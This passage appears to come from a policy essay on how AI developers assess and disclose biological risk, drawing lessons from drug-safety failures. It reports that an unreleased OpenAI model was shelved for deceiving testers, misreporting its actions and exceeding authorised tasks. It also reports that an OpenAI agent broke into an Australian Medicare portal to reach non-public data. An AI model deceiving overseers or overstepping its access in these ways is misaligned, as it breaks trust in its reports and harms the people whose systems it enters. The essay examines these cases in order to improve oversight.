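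SecureBio wants standard tests that evaluators apply to every model with the same settings, so that scores are comparable across companies and over time. For uplift trials, researchers would also need to agree on a main task and comparator, and publish how many people succeeded in each group. They should register trials before starting them, as Hong and colleagues did, so that outsiders could see which ones never reported results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small descriptive study, gives another reason for larger trials. A larger group is more likely to include people who use a model in unusual ways, and those uses may matter more than the average.

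Researchers would still argue over pooled results. They disagreed about rosiglitazone for years partly because adverse events were rare, which made the answer depend on the statistical method, and successes in uplift trials are also rare. But a pooled estimate clearly above 1 would reveal a risk that each developer had separately called insignificant.

### Adding safeguards when nobody can rule out the risk

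Developers can reply that these weaknesses matter less if they respond to uncertainty with caution. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a capability threshold and for one that it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, though it had not determined that it was. It kept the option of removing them if later tests were reassuring.

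Under this rule, a small or confusing trial leads to more protection, whereas the FDA left rofecoxib's label unchanged for 22 months while it was unsure how to interpret VIGOR. Ho and Berg sharply criticize the biology tests, yet they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision, because the tests made the danger plausible without proving it. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. The METR essay also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that a model needs them, because they take months to develop and get better with use.

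The rule works only if the developer applies it strictly when deciding that a model is safe. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, citing its uplift ratio of 1.70 and other evidence that the model was weaker. If the "±" figures are standard deviations, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 2.5, below the limit of 2.8. If they are half the width of a confidence interval, the upper end is about 3.0, and the trial could not rule out an unacceptable uplift. A reader cannot tell from the published trial whether Sonnet 4 passed Anthropic's own test.

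The rule also protects people only from uncertainty that the developer recognises. TeGenero trusted accurate data from an unsuitable animal. A developer that used the wrong comparator or the wrong kind of participant could get a precise, reassuring result and rule out the danger without the rule ever requiring caution.

The rule may also be harder to follow at CB-2, where Anthropic has released models that it thinks probably fall short of the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out a separate threshold, for AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the same is true in biology, a strict version of the rule would require Anthropic to add the CB-2 safeguards before it could show that a model needed them.

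## How the handling of results could hide biological risk in an AI assessment

In several of the drug cases, the data existed, but a sponsor summarised it badly, each company held only its own, or an agency that knew of a problem took months to act. AI developers could miss a warning or act on it late for the same reasons. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on test design, because companies handle most results internally. Some of the best-documented episodes concern hacking or dishonest behaviour by models rather than biology.

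### Summaries written by the developer

The reviewers of BIA 10-2474 relied on a brochure in which Bial had miscopied a chart about how well the drug worked. An AI developer has more control than Bial did over what outsiders read, because it chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the system card.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. These developers published more detail than most, yet seven of the standard's 23 criteria went unmet for every test in all three cards. For example, no developer stated precisely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

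In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as its earlier model o1. It had asked the models to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct statement and no incorrect one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that readers could not see in the April results. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI reported those results, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses the harder scoring.

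Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

Readers can check a developer's summary of test results more directly when the outside evaluator publishes its own report. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. OpenAI then summarised the findings in its system card.

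| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's summary of it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Above every human expert's score | The same |
| Refusals compared with the previous model | "Consistent with" models such as GPT-5.4 | "Stronger guardrails" than the previous leading model |
| Reliability of refusals | Rewording a request could weaken them, and some still contained useful information | Not mentioned |
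| Resistance to a determined user | Uncertain | The same |
| Main concern | Help with sophisticated planning by experts | The same |

OpenAI's summary is broadly fair because it includes the most worrying conclusion. But it presents a finding of no clear difference as an improvement and leaves out a weakness. The published report gives little support for the claim of stronger guardrails. The refusal rate SecureBio measured for harmful prompts was lower than GPT-5.4's, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because the GPT-5.4 figure included the safety filters. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft or from conversations with the testers, but a reader of the card could not know that.

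The version tested also matters. On SecureBio's hardest knowledge test, the later pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. OpenAI's card for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7% on that test and Sol at 68.3%. Sol's gain is about 15 points over the pre-release score and about 9 over the score in the card. The higher GPT-5.5 score may come from SecureBio's planned retest of the released model or from a change in the test's settings.

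SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations in June 2026, so the results came too late to inform the first release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, which SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI could reasonably choose to refuse fewer of these prompts, since many also have legitimate uses, and the model correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts. But OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work in the system card covers the model's abilities without giving a refusal rate.

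The card may be the public's only source of information about government testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.5 with its refusals reduced. In one sentence on the biology result, OpenAI reports no "broad increase" in abilities relevant to national security compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. This wording does not rule out a narrow increase, and the card does not include the tasks or scores that would show whether there was one.

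The developer also sets the thresholds that its models must stay below. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI set the threshold for concern on a difficult prediction task at identifying working proteins in 50% of attempts. In the GPT-5.6 card, it lowered that threshold to 30% but raised the one for a DNA design task from 80% to 90%, which made it harder for a model to cause concern on the DNA task. OpenAI explains that it consulted 20 independent experts. Neither change affected the conclusion, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.6% on the protein task and 13.7% on the DNA task.

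Selective reporting could distort a score without anyone falsifying it. If a model's true average is 50% and repeated runs have a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of five runs will average about 44%. Under the reporting format in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a developer would disclose whether it had tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and give a timeline of who received each result and when.

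*Evaluation Cards* also describes how a developer can commit to a secret test plan. Before testing, the developer writes down the questions, the number of runs and the score that would change its decision. It then publishes only a hash of the document, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Afterwards, an auditor reads the plan, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. The public then knows that the developer fixed its criteria in advance, but doesn't see any dangerous material. A company could register several plans and show the auditor only the most convenient one, so the auditor would need to account for every registered plan.

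A simpler safeguard is to let evaluators publish. SecureBio says OpenAI advised it on getting the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, but that it kept control of its methods. It follows independence principles based on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that such openness is inconsistent, and that developers often mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods in any detail. Without SecureBio's separate report, outsiders could not have noticed the differences in the GPT-5.5 card.

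### Separate files at separate companies

Merck and Pfizer each held the results of the trials of their own COX-2 drugs, and the FDA recognised a risk shared by the whole class only after comparing the drugs in 2005. Similarly, an AI developer might discover that a standard biology test understates what models can do, or that a common type of safeguard fails, while its competitors keep relying on the same test or safeguard.

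The companies can share such discoveries through the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has used them to share an unpublished biology result. They are also voluntary, and companies have reasons to hold back, since a failed safeguard is embarrassing and a test result may reveal how well an unreleased model performs.

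Governments receive some information from several developers, so CAISI could compare models that their makers would not show one another. OpenAI, for example, previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities to the American government before launch and limited early access at the government's request. But the one sentence OpenAI published about CAISI's biology findings on GPT-5.5 reports a comparison only with another OpenAI model.

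Outside evaluators have built the best public comparison so far. SecureBio's dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, on more than a dozen measures. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the share of risky prompts refused varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models from ten developers, all given the same test. One company's careful safeguards are therefore weak evidence of what a person can get from AI models in general, because someone refused by one model can try another.

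SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without its content filters but compared it with other models whose safeguards were still on, a weakness that only the developers can remove. On a test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. SecureBio corrects for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 7 right has a raw score of 7% and a corrected score of 70%. The corrected score is too high if the model refused the hardest questions, and too low if it answered only the hardest.

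For a fair comparison, every developer would have to give the same evaluator a version of its model without safeguards, under the same conditions. The evaluator would also need permission to publish the comparison, because a company could otherwise agree to the test and then veto an unflattering result.

### Warnings from staff

FDA safety staff wanted a boxed warning on rosiglitazone more than a year before the agency asked for one. At an AI company, the people who test a model for biological risk usually work for the managers who want to release it, and no outside body receives their advice.

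OpenAI has shown that internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

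The cancellation disrupted OpenAI's plans to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and will investigate the cause of the problems.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can win an argument, but weaker evidence that they would win one about biology. The failures concerned honesty and obedience, which customers would have noticed, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A biology test that suggests a slightly higher risk of a rare attack creates less commercial pressure to wait, because customers would see nothing wrong with the product. The public account also lacks detail.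 Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them.

Staff have also complained that warnings are ignored. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressure to finish the safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. These complaints show that testers and managers can disagree about whether testing has been adequate, and that the public may learn of it only when somebody resigns or talks to a reporter.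 However, the complaints are two years old, and neither identified a biological danger that managers had ignored.

Many employees may not know enough to object to an assessment. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the board received the results of its assessments, but most staff received summaries with highly sensitive information removed, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). This is a sensible precaution with biological material, but it means that few people can notice a mistake, and that a dissenter may have no colleagues outside the team who can judge the dispute.

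The STREAM standard would help by having developers report how much time they allowed for interpreting results before release and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. An auditor could also log every recommendation from the testing team to delay, restrict or retest a model, with the decision that followed. The FDA could not give congressional investigators such a list in 2006 because nobody had tracked the safety office's advice. With such a log, outsiders could tell whether the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was typical or whether, for example, only one warning in ten succeeds.

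Legal protection for staff is another safeguard. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The channel is less useful in a team so small that everyone would know who had written the report.

### Late disclosure

The FDA had VIGOR's heart results for 22 months before rofecoxib's label described them. The best-documented delay in AI involves a breach of an Australian government website, which is outside biology, but it shows where delays can arise before the people who need to know about an event find out.

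An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to reach non-public data elsewhere, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

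- **19 June 2026:** the agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after searching billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff noticed the email in a daily check.
- **15 September:** they confirmed the vulnerability, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
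- **19 September:** the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference, and counts 84 days until the email. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the breach for about eight weeks of that time. A rule requiring disclosure immediately on discovery would have shortened the delay by at most the remaining four weeks. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have had to search its records sooner or prevent the breach.

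OpenAI attributed the four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company does need to check before accusing its own model of a break-in, but OpenAI could have privately warned the agency that it was checking and let the agency look for itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since accepted that it should have told those affected sooner, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email.

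The government was also slow, and had its own reasons to keep quiet. Officials rated the breach as low impact. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to make anything public "without mutual agreement". The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after a minister's adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had been told.

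On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six cases. Tom's Hardware notes that the Australian breach was not among them. Under the framework, cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", partly for security. It is reasonable to delay telling the public, because announcing a flaw before the owner has fixed it helps attackers, but security does not explain why OpenAI told the owner nothing for a month.

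After releasing a model, a developer might find that a test had badly underestimated its biological capabilities, or that its filters had been letting dangerous answers through. Publishing that at once could encourage people to try the model, so there is a stronger reason to briefly delay telling the public than there was in Australia. That reason does not justify withholding the finding from a government or from the evaluators who tested the model. An outsider could detect delay if the developer recorded the dates on which it first suspected the problem, confirmed it and told each party.

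### Thresholds with gaps between them

European regulators wrote their 2007 guideline after TGN1412, and BIA 10-2474 counted as an ordinary drug under it. AI developers also write their thresholds around the dangers they have in mind. OpenAI's High level covers novices and known threats, and its Critical level mainly covers experts and new threats. Neither clearly covers a model that helps an expert with a known threat.

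SecureBio's findings fall partly in that gap. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's refusals probably limited its help to novices, but that experienced people might still get useful research direction from it. OpenAI reports that SecureBio thought GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level and below them on all three tests for the Critical level.

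The gap matters little for the general public, because the safeguards for the High level apply to experts and novices alike. It matters more where a company relaxes those safeguards. OpenAI plans to reserve its most sensitive biological capabilities for "trusted defenders", most of whom are experts. The threshold for their access should therefore be based on how much a model helps experts, including with threats that already exist.

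Specialised biological design tools, which are models trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, create another gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes a recent example in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). In December 2025 the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, which combines protein-design functions that previously required several separate models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Meanwhile, general-purpose coding agents have made such tools easier for people without computing skills to use.

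Rules based on the amount of computing used in training tend to miss biological AI tools. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. ESM3, a large protein model announced in 2024, used about 10²⁴, a hundredth as many. Most of these tools have no dangerous use, and there are good reasons not to regulate every academic protein model like a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But a model's size is a poor guide to what it adds in biology.

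Developers can document a specialised model separately and restrict who uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI gives access only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. A university that publishes a design tool for anyone to download cannot restrict it in the same way.

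No threshold covers a combination of tools from different makers. Suppose a project has two difficult steps. A chatbot raises the chance of completing the first from 50% to 80%, a 1.6-fold increase, and a design tool raises the chance of completing the second from 20% to 60%, a threefold increase. If the steps are independent, someone who uses both tools is 4.8 times as likely to finish as someone who uses neither. Yet each product would pass a test that allowed up to a fourfold increase.

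Evaluators have begun to test such combinations. SecureBio tests whether a general model can operate biological design tools, and whether it can rebuild a published tool from the scientific paper that describes it. In the second test, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance. Withholding a tool's code may therefore offer less protection than it once did. If developers published the kinds of user, threat and tool they considered for each threshold, outside specialists could look for the ones they had left out.

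### Why a mistaken assessment may never come to light

Drug regulators eventually discovered most of their errors because doctors, trials or health records showed what happened to people who took the drugs. VIGOR took about a year to reveal a difference that the approval trials had missed, and a system such as Sentinel might find such a difference in weeks. Misuse of an AI model for biological weapons leaves no comparable record. It is likely to be very rare, the people involved would hide it, and most attempts would probably fail without anyone noticing.

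The absence of attacks is therefore almost no evidence about whether an assessment was right. The Active Site trial's forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, or 0.7% if the trial had found a large uplift. Suppose these were the true yearly risks in two worlds. The chance of ten years without such an outbreak would be 97% in the first (0.997¹⁰) and 93% in the second (0.993¹⁰). Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely would, after ten years without an outbreak, put the chance of being in the safer one at 51%.

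Even a biological attack would not by itself show whether an assessment had missed a model's risk. Investigators would have to find out whether the attacker had used the model, then estimate whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Rosiglitazone's critics, by contrast, could compare thousands of patients on the drug with thousands on other treatments. Even in cybersecurity, where a break-in usually leaves traces, the Medicare breach went unnoticed until OpenAI investigated.

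A developer whose model runs on its own servers can search old conversations for signs of misuse, and repeat the search when it learns of a new warning sign. This is the nearest thing AI has to a health-records database. The developer would see the questions and answers but not what the user did next, and would mostly find the kinds of misuse it already knew how to recognise. It could find nothing for models whose weights anyone can download.

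Companies that make DNA to order could supply evidence that does not depend on the AI developer. Many screen orders for dangerous sequences, and NTI reports the first serious bipartisan legislation in the United States to make screening mandatory. A shared record of suspicious orders would show whether attempts were rising, whichever model customers used. It would miss attempts that never led to an order, and it could not easily separate the effect of AI from other causes.

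### Incident-reporting duties at the end of 2026

California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering one, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of incident:

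- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a biological attack, that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Three of the four require that harm has already happened. The duty probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody, and probably would not cover a near miss in biology for the same reason. New York's RAISE Act, not yet in force, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

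Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to harm such as death, serious damage to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that signed the code of practice accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Australia had no dedicated reporting duty when OpenAI's agent broke into its portal. Its government is considering mandatory reporting and, according to Information Age, now has another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

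A developer can discover that it misjudged a model before anybody is hurt. California's duty to report incidents does not cover that discovery, but the EU's code requires a signatory to update the risk report it sent to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its grounds for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. The office still depends on the company to recognise its own mistake.
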